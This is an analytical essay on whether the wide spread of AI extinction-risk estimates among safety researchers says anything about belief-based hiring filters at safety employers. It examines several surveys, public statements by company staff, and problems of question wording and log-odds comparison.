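# What the spread of AI risk estimates among safety researchers shows about hiring

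## What is claimed and where selection can happen

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns the risk that AI might kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Safety researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) polled staff at several employers for *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), and their answers ranged from about 2% to over 95%. As a group, safety researchers also put the risk higher than most AI researchers do, though the size of the gap depends a good deal on which surveys one compares.

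People draw opposite conclusions about employers from these facts. The no-filter reading is that the wide spread proves employers do not screen out optimists, because people with low estimates have jobs. The filter reading is that the high average proves employers do screen them out. An "optimist" here is someone who thinks the risk is low (under 5%, where a number is needed), and a hiring filter is any employer practice that, intentionally or not, makes an applicant's chance of an offer depend on their estimate.

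### Who has argued each reading

The best-known statement close to the filter reading comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They give several reasons why estimates may be too high. People become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and then they hear that message constantly. Among safety researchers, they write, "the echo chamber can be deafening", and giving a high estimate seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause. They republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction denying that forecasters mean to mislead anyone.

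Narayanan and Kapoor describe who enters the field, what people hear once they are there, and what answers they feel they ought to give, but not what employers do. If their account is right, an organisation that hired from its applicants by lottery would still end up with staff who are worried about AI risk.

A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects*, is more closely related to hiring. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement with close ties to AI safety.) The post lists beliefs that the community may hold only because of who joined it. These include beliefs that certain people should be trusted to do the research because they have published arguments the community already accepts. An employer who chose staff on that basis would be filtering applicants by their views, but the post contains no evidence that any employer does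 this.

The no-filter reading has no obvious defender in print, and people mostly make the point in passing. Two published arguments give it some support. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to cynics who think AI companies manufacture alarm for profit. His main evidence is that experts outside the companies are just as concerned. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly severe. This is good evidence against the idea that companies create the worry, but it is weaker against the idea that they pick people from the worried end of a varied population, and it does not depend on the spread of estimates at all. Alexander also lists people who left the companies and kept warning about AI, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who puts the chance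 that AI kills everyone at about 80%. But people who quit to raise an alarm are hardly a representative sample of former staff.

The other argument is philosophical. In *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, Finnur Dellsén argues that disagreement among experts on an issue gives outsiders a reason to trust them on what they agree about. The argument is about scientific experts in general. Applied to AI safety, it would be roughly that researchers who openly give estimates of 3% and 80% are evidently free to differ, so their shared view that the risk deserves serious work looks less like the product of a loyalty test. But disagreement among people in the field doesn't show how many dissenters never entered it.

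People who share an outlook can also give very different risk estimates. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds AI safety work, ran an essay contest on AI and disclosed its judges' views. The judges put the chance of existential catastrophe at anywhere from about 5% to about 50% if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person in all areas) arrived by 2070. They were not a safety team, and some came from the organisation's global health side. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the organiser called the contest "one small push against groupthink at Open Phil" and expected most entries to come from people with the same basic worldview as the staff. The tenfold range alone would not have revealed this concern about groupthink.

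### What a risk estimate is, and how to compare two of them

From here on, a risk estimate means the probability that a person gives to human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI. Insiders call it p(doom), but "doom" is often used loosely. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an Axios article on the public alarm of September 2026, describes it as a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, had just put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". We can't tell from these figures which man is more worried, because Hubinger's covers only extinction within ten years, while Amodei's has no time limit and could include outcomes short of extinction.

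Even where two people answer the same question, percentages are a poor ruler at the low end. Someone who moves from 1% to 5% has decided that catastrophe is five times as likely as they used to think. Someone who moves from 50% to 54% has barely changed their mind. The usual remedy is to convert each probability p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The log-odds of an event is the natural logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. For 5% the ratio is 0.05/0.95, and its logarithm is −2.94. For 25% the ratio is one third, which gives −1.10. For 50% the ratio is 1, which gives 0. On this scale, going from 1% to 5% is a change of 1.65, while going from 50% to 54% is a change of only 0.16.

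The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between two spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor report figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The Open Philanthropy judges' estimates ran from 5% to 50%. In percentage points, the experts' middle half is narrower than the judges' entire range, at about 12 points against 45. In log-odds it is wider, at 4.0 units against 2.9. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison doesn't support a conclusion about Open Philanthropy, but it does show why readers should ask which scale is being used before accepting that a spread is wide.

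A wide spread of risk estimates among staff counts against a hiring filter only to the extent that it matches the spread among the people who applied. Applicants may already disagree enormously. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Richard Hanania describes a 2022 chart on which experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100%, spread roughly evenly on a log scale.

### The employers

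Safety researchers work for four kinds of employer. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research rely mostly on donors' money. Some universities have safety research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. More recently, governments have set up institutes, the best known of which is the UK AI Security Institute.

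Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on how the field moved out of the universities, shows that companies, non-profits and universities draw different people, partly for reasons connected with belief. Companies have the most advanced models and pay more. The average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. The non-profits' donors often have strong ties to effective altruism. Academics long regarded the subject as fringe, and Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. Jacob Hilton, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, points out that a person who expects AGI within two years may see no time for writing papers. That person will probably not choose a university, even one that is open to their views.

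### Five stages before anyone answers a survey

Safety researchers pass through several stages before they are surveyed, and each stage can change the average or the spread of the group's risk estimates.

1. Entering the field. Many prominent researchers, Transformer reports, credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, with their decision to join. Someone who reads the same essays and finds them silly goes off and does something else.
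2. Applying for a post. Training programmes already narrow the applicant pool at this point. The largest names include MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors; its applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.
3. Getting hired. Here, and only here, the employer chooses.
4. Changing one's mind on the job, because of colleagues' arguments, what the models turn out to do, or plain social pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor's echo chamber belongs mostly at this stage.
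5. Leaving. This can work in either direction. An optimist may drift into better-paid product work, while Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

The survey itself can add more selection. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 safety experts, the interviewer approached only people who were at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, and found nobody at MIRI available. The sample was therefore short of people at both ends of the range of views on AI risk. A reader of *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, the thread in which Bensinger invited guesses about his results, similarly asked whether only sympathisers had received or answered his poll.

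For the filter reading to hold, the effect has to arise at the third stage. A high average could come from any of them.

### Schneider's account of why colleagues resemble each other

Organisational psychologists have studied much the same sequence since the 1980s. The standard account is Benjamin Schneider's 1987 article "The People Make the Place". Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise it as a cycle in which an organisation attracts people who resemble those already there, selects the applicants who resemble them most, and tends to lose the misfits who get in anyway. Schneider called these steps attraction, selection and attrition, and predicted that over the years they make the people in an organisation psychologically alike. A safety organisation with worried founders could therefore end up with worried staff even if nobody planned it or wrote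 a rule about beliefs.

It is less clear how alike colleagues actually become. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction step by giving each participant job offers from two organisations and recording which one they accepted. If Schneider was right, the two organisations should have drawn people with different psychological needs. But the two groups were substantially similar. They differed in only one of the needs measured, the need for achievement, which the researchers took as weak support at best.

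That result covers one of the three steps, and it concerns needs, whereas AI safety employers might sort people by belief. Opinions about extinction could sort people more strongly than the need for achievement does, because they directly affect whether the job seems worth doing. These opinions can also change after a person joins, and the cycle has no separate step for that.

Schneider's prediction is about each organisation separately. This matters for the no-filter reading because, if every employer hired only people close to its own view, a survey that pooled them all would still show a very wide spread. In Bensinger's poll, MIRI staff gave a mean probability of 80% that the future will lose most of its value because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended, against about 21% for OpenAI staff. Only five respondents named MIRI as their employer, so its exact figure deserves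 little weight.

### Hard filters, soft filters and accidental ones

Under a hard filter, nobody below a certain estimate gets an offer. Under a soft filter, the chance of an offer rises gradually with the estimate. For example, if each additional unit of log-odds in the estimate doubled that chance, an applicant at 25% would be about 3.6 times as likely to get an offer as an equally able one at 5%, and some of the people at 5% would still get in.

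The argument that the spread of estimates shows no filter is strong against a hard filter. One employee with an estimate of 2% is enough to rule out a 5% minimum for hiring, provided that the employee answered honestly, joined while the rule was in force and has not lowered their estimate since. The same employee is very little evidence against a soft filter, because a soft filter still lets such people through, at a lower rate.

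Filters also differ in whether they are intended. An interviewer might deliberately test beliefs by asking for a candidate's p(doom) and marking down low answers. Other practices could have a similar effect by accident. Staff refer their friends, who tend to share their opinions. A "mission fit" interview, in which candidates explain why the organisation's purpose matters to them, is easier for someone who is frightened. Required reading may matter too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that capable AI systems with very different goals will pursue many of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. The least worried experts also tended to know least about such concepts. An employer who quizzed applicants on them would probably turn away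 more optimists than pessimists, while believing that the quiz tested only competence. The quiz would test competence as well, and it is fair to expect applicants to know their field's basic concepts.

These accidental routes are plausible, but they make the claim that hiring filters by belief too easy to defend. Someone who looks for a belief test and finds none can always suppose that a subtler one exists. The claim becomes testable when its proponent names a hiring practice and predicts how it would affect the estimates found among the people hired.

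### Low risk is not the same as a solvable problem

An employer may care about a belief that the risk estimate doesn't show. Very roughly, a person's estimate is the probability they give to AI being catastrophic if nobody does anything more about it, multiplied by the probability they give to people failing to fix it in time. One researcher might put these at 20% and 50%, and another at 100% and 10%. Both report a 10% risk, but the second is much more confident that work on the problem will succeed.

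Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave the first of these judgments when he wrote, in a passage Axios quotes, that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." He did not say there how likely he thinks better alignment is to arrive in time.

Employers have an ordinary reason to want staff who believe the work can succeed, and they can want this without objecting to low risk estimates. Selecting for this belief would most often exclude people with the highest estimates. An interviewer who asks whether alignment is solvable might reject a candidate who puts the risk at 95% and thinks the attempt is nearly hopeless, but hire one who puts it at 2%.

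## Collecting the surveys of safety researchers

Most of the published evidence on safety researchers' risk estimates comes from three surveys, two from 2021 and one from February 2026. The surveys differed in their questions and in their mix of respondents. A fourth survey, from 2024, reached more researchers than any of these but produced no probabilities. There seems to be no representative survey of the safety teams inside AI companies, so readers have to rely on what individual employees say in public.

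### The summit survey of February 2026

The newest figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who lead work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). Before the event, the organisers asked attendees: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

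The most common answers were between 20% and 29%. A second cluster was at 50% and above, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more, which pulls the mean well above the median. The organisers gave no response rate in their summary. The 59 also exclude anyone who completed the survey but kept their answers private.

The question did not mention AI, so respondents who worry about engineered pandemics should have counted them too. One wrote that most of their figure came from the indirect effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Each person's estimate for AI alone, up to 2100, can't be higher than their answer, and for some it is probably much lower. The published sample contains no optimists, since nobody answered below 5%, but it might have contained a few if the organisers had asked only about AI.

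The attendees are also an odd sample for judging hiring, because they are leaders and prominent thinkers, while most people hired by safety organisations are presumably more junior. The organisers warned that the group was self-selected and probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work.

Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher in Prague, objected more sharply in the comments on the results that the organisers had chosen attendees heavily for "belief alignment" with one cluster of views. He associated the cluster with effective altruism and with two offices where many of its members work, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He described an echo chamber in which the organisers invite people partly because they share the cluster's ideas, tell them to read memos by some of its most central members, poll them, and then present the results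 as what leaders and key thinkers in the field agree on. He guessed that the cluster accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

One of the organisers replied that the point about selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought Kulveit had exaggerated the influence of the reading. The organisers had at first highlighted some memos but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Many attendees had probably completed the survey before opening the memos or seeing the full agenda, though the organiser did not have complete data on this. The survey gave the organiser the impression that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

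Another commenter thought that this reply missed the point, because people who take existential risk seriously belong to several camps. Besides the cluster that Kulveit described, the commenter listed MIRI, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning, researchers who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. The commenter thought a good test of diversity was whether the organisers had invited each camp's strongest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five camps had decent representation.

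Kulveit's worry about the memos applies mainly to another part of the survey, where attendees said which dangers deserve more money and effort. Several widely read memos had emphasized the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then wanted more resources for addressing it. A few days' reading seems less likely to change an estimate of extinction risk that someone has held for years. The choice of guests matters more for the risk estimates and may have narrowed their spread. MIRI's staff tend to give very high estimates and academics outside the field lower ones, so a meeting with few people from either group would be missing people at both ends of the range.

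In the exchange, an organiser accepted that the group had come together partly because of shared views, yet the answers still ranged from 5% to 95%. This bears directly on the argument about employers, because people selected for a belief can evidently still give very different estimates, at least when the belief is that the risk deserves attention and no particular estimate is required.

### Bensinger's survey of May 2021

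Bensinger's poll, the source of the usually cited range, ran from 3 to 26 May 2021. He sent it directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked a contact at each of five organisations to pass it on to colleagues working on long-term AI questions. The five organisations were OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Open Philanthropy, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford that has since closed.

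About 117 people received the survey, and 44 (38%) answered. The 117 is a rough figure because Bensinger's contact at OpenAI posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members and told people to reply only if they fitted his description, so he had to rely on her guess at how many did. Seventeen of the 44 respondents gave no affiliation, and nobody named DeepMind. The survey therefore provides a good deal of information about a pool of people around these organisations, but much less about the spread of estimates inside any one of them.

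Bensinger asked two questions about the chance that the future turns out far worse than it might have. In the first, the cause was humanity doing too little technical safety research, and in the second, it was AI systems failing to do what the people who deployed them intended. He asked both in case some people thought that even an enormous research effort would leave a serious risk of misaligned AI. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

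The lowest pair of answers that Bensinger quotes in *Existential risk from AI survey results* is 1.9% and 2%, and the highest is 98% and 96%. The respondent who gave the lowest pair put the chance of people achieving AGI at about 94%, and explained that the low figures therefore did not come from doubts about the technology. Bensinger quoted only respondents who had left substantive comments, so the full set may include more extreme answers.

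The 2% answer is the best single piece of evidence that organisations don't screen out people with low risk estimates, because the respondent expected AGI, thought it would very probably not go badly, and worked on long-term AI risk anyway. But Bensinger quoted the answer without identifying the respondent's employer. The answer alone can't rule out that a particular organisation requires a minimum risk estimate, and the respondent might have been one of the people who had recently left OpenAI.

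Bensinger's survey also tested a prediction he had made in 2017, after talking with a researcher outside MIRI whom he trusted. He had written that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would say there was more than a 10% chance that the research community would fail to solve some technical safety problem and that the future would permanently lose much of its value as a result. He repeated the prediction in a forum argument in 2021, which led him to run the survey. His first question was reasonably close to the original claim.

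Nineteen respondents said that they were researchers and that they worked at one of those organisations. Eleven of them (58%) gave a probability above 10%, as did 10 of the 15 who did technical safety research (67%). Bensinger thought the gap between these results and his original claim partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but he also said it cast some doubt on the claim.

His prediction missed partly because of where he set the threshold. Five of the 15 technical researchers gave 10% or less, and his list of overlapping answers shows that at least two of them gave exactly 10%. If he had predicted "10% or more", at least 12 of the 15 (80%) would have qualified. In a sample this small, one or two answers can determine whether a prediction looks right. The other four of the 19 worked only on strategy, and three of them gave 10% or less.

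Even so, eight of 19 researchers at well-known safety employers gave 10% or less, while someone who worked in the field had expected no more than about four. If these organisations had a shared practice of turning away anyone at or below 10%, it was failing. The evidence is a little weaker because the first question covers only harm that more technical research could have prevented, so some of the eight may have given a higher figure for AI risk as a whole.

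### The survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett

Another survey came out within weeks of Bensinger's and produced noticeably lower figures. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI. They approached 135 researchers, and 75 (56%) answered. Like Bensinger, they approached people at FHI, MIRI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, but they left out OpenAI and DeepMind. They added some independent researchers and a longer list of smaller or broader organisations, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Canadian AI institute Mila, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington.

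Respondents estimated the chance that AI would ever cause an existential catastrophe by picking the nearest percentage from a list. The definition covered the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential, including cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it achieves far less than it could have. The mean estimate was 23% and the median was 10%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the mean was 12% and the median was 5%.

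These figures are lower than Bensinger's, which is surprising because Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also counted deliberate misuse, which should push answers up. Bensinger's second question covered only AI systems that do not do what their deployers intend, yet its median answer was 30%, three times theirs.

MIRI staff explain some of the gap. Five of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. When Bensinger removed the MIRI staff and everyone who had given no affiliation, the mean for his second question fell from 40% to 28%, fairly close to the other survey's mean of 23%. The median fell only to 26%, still far above the other survey's 10%. Wording and non-response may account for much of the remaining gap. Two competent surveys of overlapping groups in the same year still gave quite different estimates of how worried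 the typical safety researcher was, so anyone who calls the field's average suspiciously high has to say which average they mean.

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked respondents how high the risk would be if AI safety and governance got no further money or work from people sympathetic to effective altruism, longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority) or the rationalist movement. The mean estimate rose to 32% and the median to 25%. On average, respondents expected this work to remove a little over a quarter of the risk that would otherwise exist. Some may have given low estimates because they trusted the field to succeed.

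The researchers also disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen. In another part of the survey, respondents assumed that an AI catastrophe had occurred and divided the probability among five scenarios and a category for everything else. The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, but individual answers were far less even. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one person, and 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

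Two people who both put the total risk at 10% may disagree about which scenarios are likely. An organisation that builds its research around one scenario might prefer applicants who find that scenario likely. Even if it selected strongly for that belief, its staff's estimates of total risk could vary as much as those of all applicants.

### What AE Studio asked in 2024

The largest of these surveys covered about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It can't settle the question because its published results don't include estimates of the probability of catastrophe. The technology company AE Studio described the survey in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale and filled in questionnaires about personality and moral values.

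A few of the statements are indirectly related to risk. Researchers generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrives. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and most did not expect AGI within five years. None of these answers can be converted into a risk estimate. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well want a pause, since a 5% chance of everyone dying is alarming, and someone who puts it at 90% might oppose a pause because they think it would fail.

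AE Studio also asked respondents to predict how the alignment community as a whole would answer. They wrongly expected most of their colleagues to think AGI would arrive within five years, and they underestimated how hopeful their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. These misperceptions could have some of the effects of a hiring filter even if employers do nothing. An applicant who thinks everyone on a team is terrified might not mention a low risk estimate in the interview, or might never apply.

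The company recruited almost entirely by posting on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Nobody knows how many researchers saw the posts, so the response rate is unknown. One reader who gave up partway through the survey called it long and poorly worded in places. The reader expected a little-known for-profit sponsor to put off busy researchers and the sample to lean towards junior, less involved people.

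AE Studio replied that about 80% of the respondents had funding, about 75% had worked in alignment for more than a year, and respondents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and many other organisations. This is decent evidence that they were real alignment researchers, but it doesn't address the worry about which alignment researchers responded. Most were under 30, though 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation.

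In the 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, from the same year, the interviewer did ask each expert for a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The interviewer changed the questions as the series went on and did not always word them the same way, so the answers are not a uniform measurement. Critics have also questioned how varied the group was. In the comments on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a post on the same interviews, one reader described the interviewees as close allies or grantees of Open Philanthropy. The reader meant shared offices, friends and culture more than money, since the field's grantees get anywhere from 5% to nearly all of their funds from Open Philanthropy.

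### The missing surveys of company safety teams

To find out what share of a company's safety team thinks AI risk is low, a researcher would need a list of the team, answers from nearly all of them or from a random sample, and a way to assure staff that managers would not see individual answers. No company appears to have published such a survey, and no outside group appears to have carried one out.

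AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, has come closest to trying. It invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about their concerns and how they raise them, and it promised a report. But employees from any department could take part, and those with concerns have the most reason to respond. AIWI also says it does not compare or rank companies. Its report may show how safe staff feel speaking up, but it is unlikely to show how risk estimates differ between companies' safety teams.

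The nearest thing to a whole team's opinion is a 2022 post in which members of DeepMind's alignment team said how much they agreed with each of a list of arguments that AGI would lead to ruin. One forum reader inferred from it that at least a couple of people on the team probably put the odds of doom above 50%. This may be right, but agreement with arguments is a poor guide to a probability. A researcher could accept most of the arguments and still expect people to avoid ruin, or reject most of them and still think ruin likely because of the rest.

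Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, has informally described the views of its staff. He declined to give an official probability but wrote that, on average, his colleagues were close to treating all outcomes, from very good to very bad, as equally plausible. He said that some were very pessimistic, others were optimistic, and they argued about it a good deal, but they broadly agreed to take the whole range seriously, including the worst cases. If Anthropic does select for belief, it probably selects for this shared attitude rather than any particular estimate. That would favor optimists who think catastrophe is improbable but worth studying over those who think the subject is silly.

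### Palisade's interviews and other public statements

In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, published video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put it at 10% or more.

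*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, summarises Palisade's own explanation of how it found these people. Palisade approached people through its existing contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams were over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and had so far released 12. Only one of the 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also said it broadly agreed with Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic had set off that month's alarm, so a sceptical employee might reasonably have hesitated to take part.

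Some of the interviews touch on motives. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report, participants insist that their fears are sincere, not marketing. They also say the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Mary Phuong of DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. Nanda said he would leave if he did not think his work directly reduced the risk. His remark suggests that worried people stay in such jobs only if they are also fairly hopeful about the work, whatever their employer wanted when it hired them.

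Other employees have spoken publicly on their own behalf. Hubinger, at Anthropic, gave his figure of over 10% while publicly backing Coxon. According to Fortune (2026), he also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, but the part of his statement that Fortune quotes gives no number. The podcaster Liron Shapira interviewed Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind over its contract with the American military, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Turner still puts P(doom) at 25%, although he thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected.

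Nanda and Hubinger each gave a minimum, and two people who both say "at least 10%" may have very different estimates. A forum user reported some years ago that Hubinger's estimate was then about 80%. An estimate of 15% would be consistent with "greater than 10 percent within the next decade," and so would 80% if most of the danger came later. According to Axios, people inside the companies may also use a 10% figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

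There are sceptics too, but they are harder to identify. The BBC quoted some in September 2026 without naming them. They may have been anonymous because people with low estimates feel pressure to keep quiet, which would give some support to the filter reading, or only because they had no permission to speak to the press. A named optimist on a company safety team, with a risk estimate and a date of hire, would be much more useful evidence than several anonymous ones.

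### Why individuals give a range but no proportions

These statements can show that researchers with certain estimates exist. If Irving says about 50% and another safety researcher says 2%, the field has employed people whose estimates are at least that far apart. This conclusion needs no statistics and doesn't depend on how the interviewers found the two researchers, as long as both answered honestly and understood the question in roughly the same way.

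The balance of opinion among the people interviewed for a film can differ from the balance on their team. Suppose a safety team has 50 worried members, who put the risk above 25%, and 50 optimists, who put it below 5%. A film-maker asks everyone for an interview, and one in ten of each group agrees, so the film has five worried people and five optimists. A second team has ten worried members and 90 optimists. Half of the worried members agree to appear, because they want to warn the public, but only one in 18 of the optimists does. This film also has five of each, though optimists make up nine tenths of the second team and only half of the first.

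If hiring filtered people by their views on AI risk, the share of optimists would differ between applicants and staff. A film of interviews can't establish that share among the staff, let alone among the applicants. Adding more interviews doesn't help if the same sort of people keep volunteering.

Vinay Prasad, in *There will always be an AI whistleblower*, makes a similar argument about news coverage. He writes that anyone who thinks a technology is powerful will expect it to do both good and harm, and that some people in any large workforce will be especially fearful. Those people are more likely to quit, and reporters are more likely to write about them when they do. Prasad asks the right question, which is what the average employee believes, but he offers no data on it either. His argument shows why public statements could easily overstate the worry inside the companies, but not by how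 much. Public statements could also miss some pessimists, since employees who stay have salaries and colleagues to think about and may keep quiet.

The three surveys that produced probabilities share the problem to a smaller degree. Each began with a list of people to ask, so its median gives some information about a group. But people still chose whether to answer, and the lists came from invitations and personal contacts. The surveys' full ranges are also less comparable than they look, because a range depends only on the highest and lowest answers and can only widen as more people respond. The range of the middle half of the answers is much steadier, but only the summit's organisers included it in their headline results.

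| Source | Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 invited attendees; no response rate in the summary | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34%, middle half 14–50%, range 5–95% |
| *Existential risk from AI survey results*, first question | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%), through direct invitations and contacts at five organisations | A drastically worse future because of too little technical safety research | Median 20%, mean about 30%, quoted answers 1.9–98% |
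| The same survey, second question | May 2021 | The same 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended | Median 30%, mean about 40%, quoted answers 2–96% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett | 2021 | 75 of 135 (56%), from a wider set of organisations | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | Median 10%, mean 23% |
| AE Studio | 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers who saw forum posts; response rate unknown | Agreement with statements, on a five-point scale | No probabilities |
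| Palisade Research interviews | September 2026 | 12 current and former company staff, through Palisade's contacts | Human extinction, in conversation | Nanda at least 10%, Irving about 50%; no distribution |

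## Checking what the reported probabilities measure

People who mostly agree can still give very different answers in a survey. They may have answered different questions, understood the same question differently, or written down a number they would have changed a week later. Similar answers can also hide disagreement, if people round to the same figures or report what they think is normal. Anyone who treats a wide spread as evidence about hiring has to work out how much of it is real disagreement.

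The argument about employers requires only that people who answer 2% are generally less worried than people who answer 50%, and that they were already less worried when an employer interviewed them. Their estimates don't have to be accurate.

### The outcome, the date and the condition

The definition of a catastrophe can affect an estimate more than the choice of respondents. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. Even a single study can use "catastrophe" for very different harms. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study of 272 experts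 in which the word covered a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to privacy.

Deadlines matter as well. In Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey, the median halved when the same people considered only the next 50 years.

Changes of wording can also produce inconsistent estimates. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, randomly gives each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. In 2023 the median was 5% when the question was about AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. It was 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when questions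 are framed differently.

Question wording has moved predicted dates even further. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the December 2024 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098.

Bensinger's two questions differed only in the cause of the disaster, yet one respondent answered 20% to the first and 90% to the second, because they thought technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. In log-odds, that person's two answers are 3.6 units apart, twice the 1.8-unit range of the middle half of answers at the 2026 summit (14% to 50%).

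Risk estimates are comparable only if people answered the same question. The usual range for safety researchers, from about 2% to over 95%, is a fair comparison because both ends come from Bensinger's survey. Company employees who gave estimates in public statements weren't all answering the same question, so a collection of those statements doesn't allow the same comparison.

### One question, several readings

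Respondents may still interpret the same question differently. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future's value would be "drastically less than it could have been", and several people who left comments had trouble with his wording. One, who answered 20% to both questions, could not tell whether the phrase covered a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still, and chose a number between the answers for the two readings. Another gave 50% for the second question but thought the answer was about 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. A third would have answered 38% instead of 56% on a literal reading of "what the people deploying them wanted", since those people might want bad things. The most pessimistic respondent Bensinger quoted would have answered 85% instead of 96% on a different view of what counts as unintended.

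These alternative readings would have moved the three answers by 1.7, 0.7 and 1.4 log-odds units. Two people picked at random from the 2026 summit would differ by about 1.5 units on average, if their answers follow a bell curve. So a different interpretation can move an answer by as much as two attendees typically differ.

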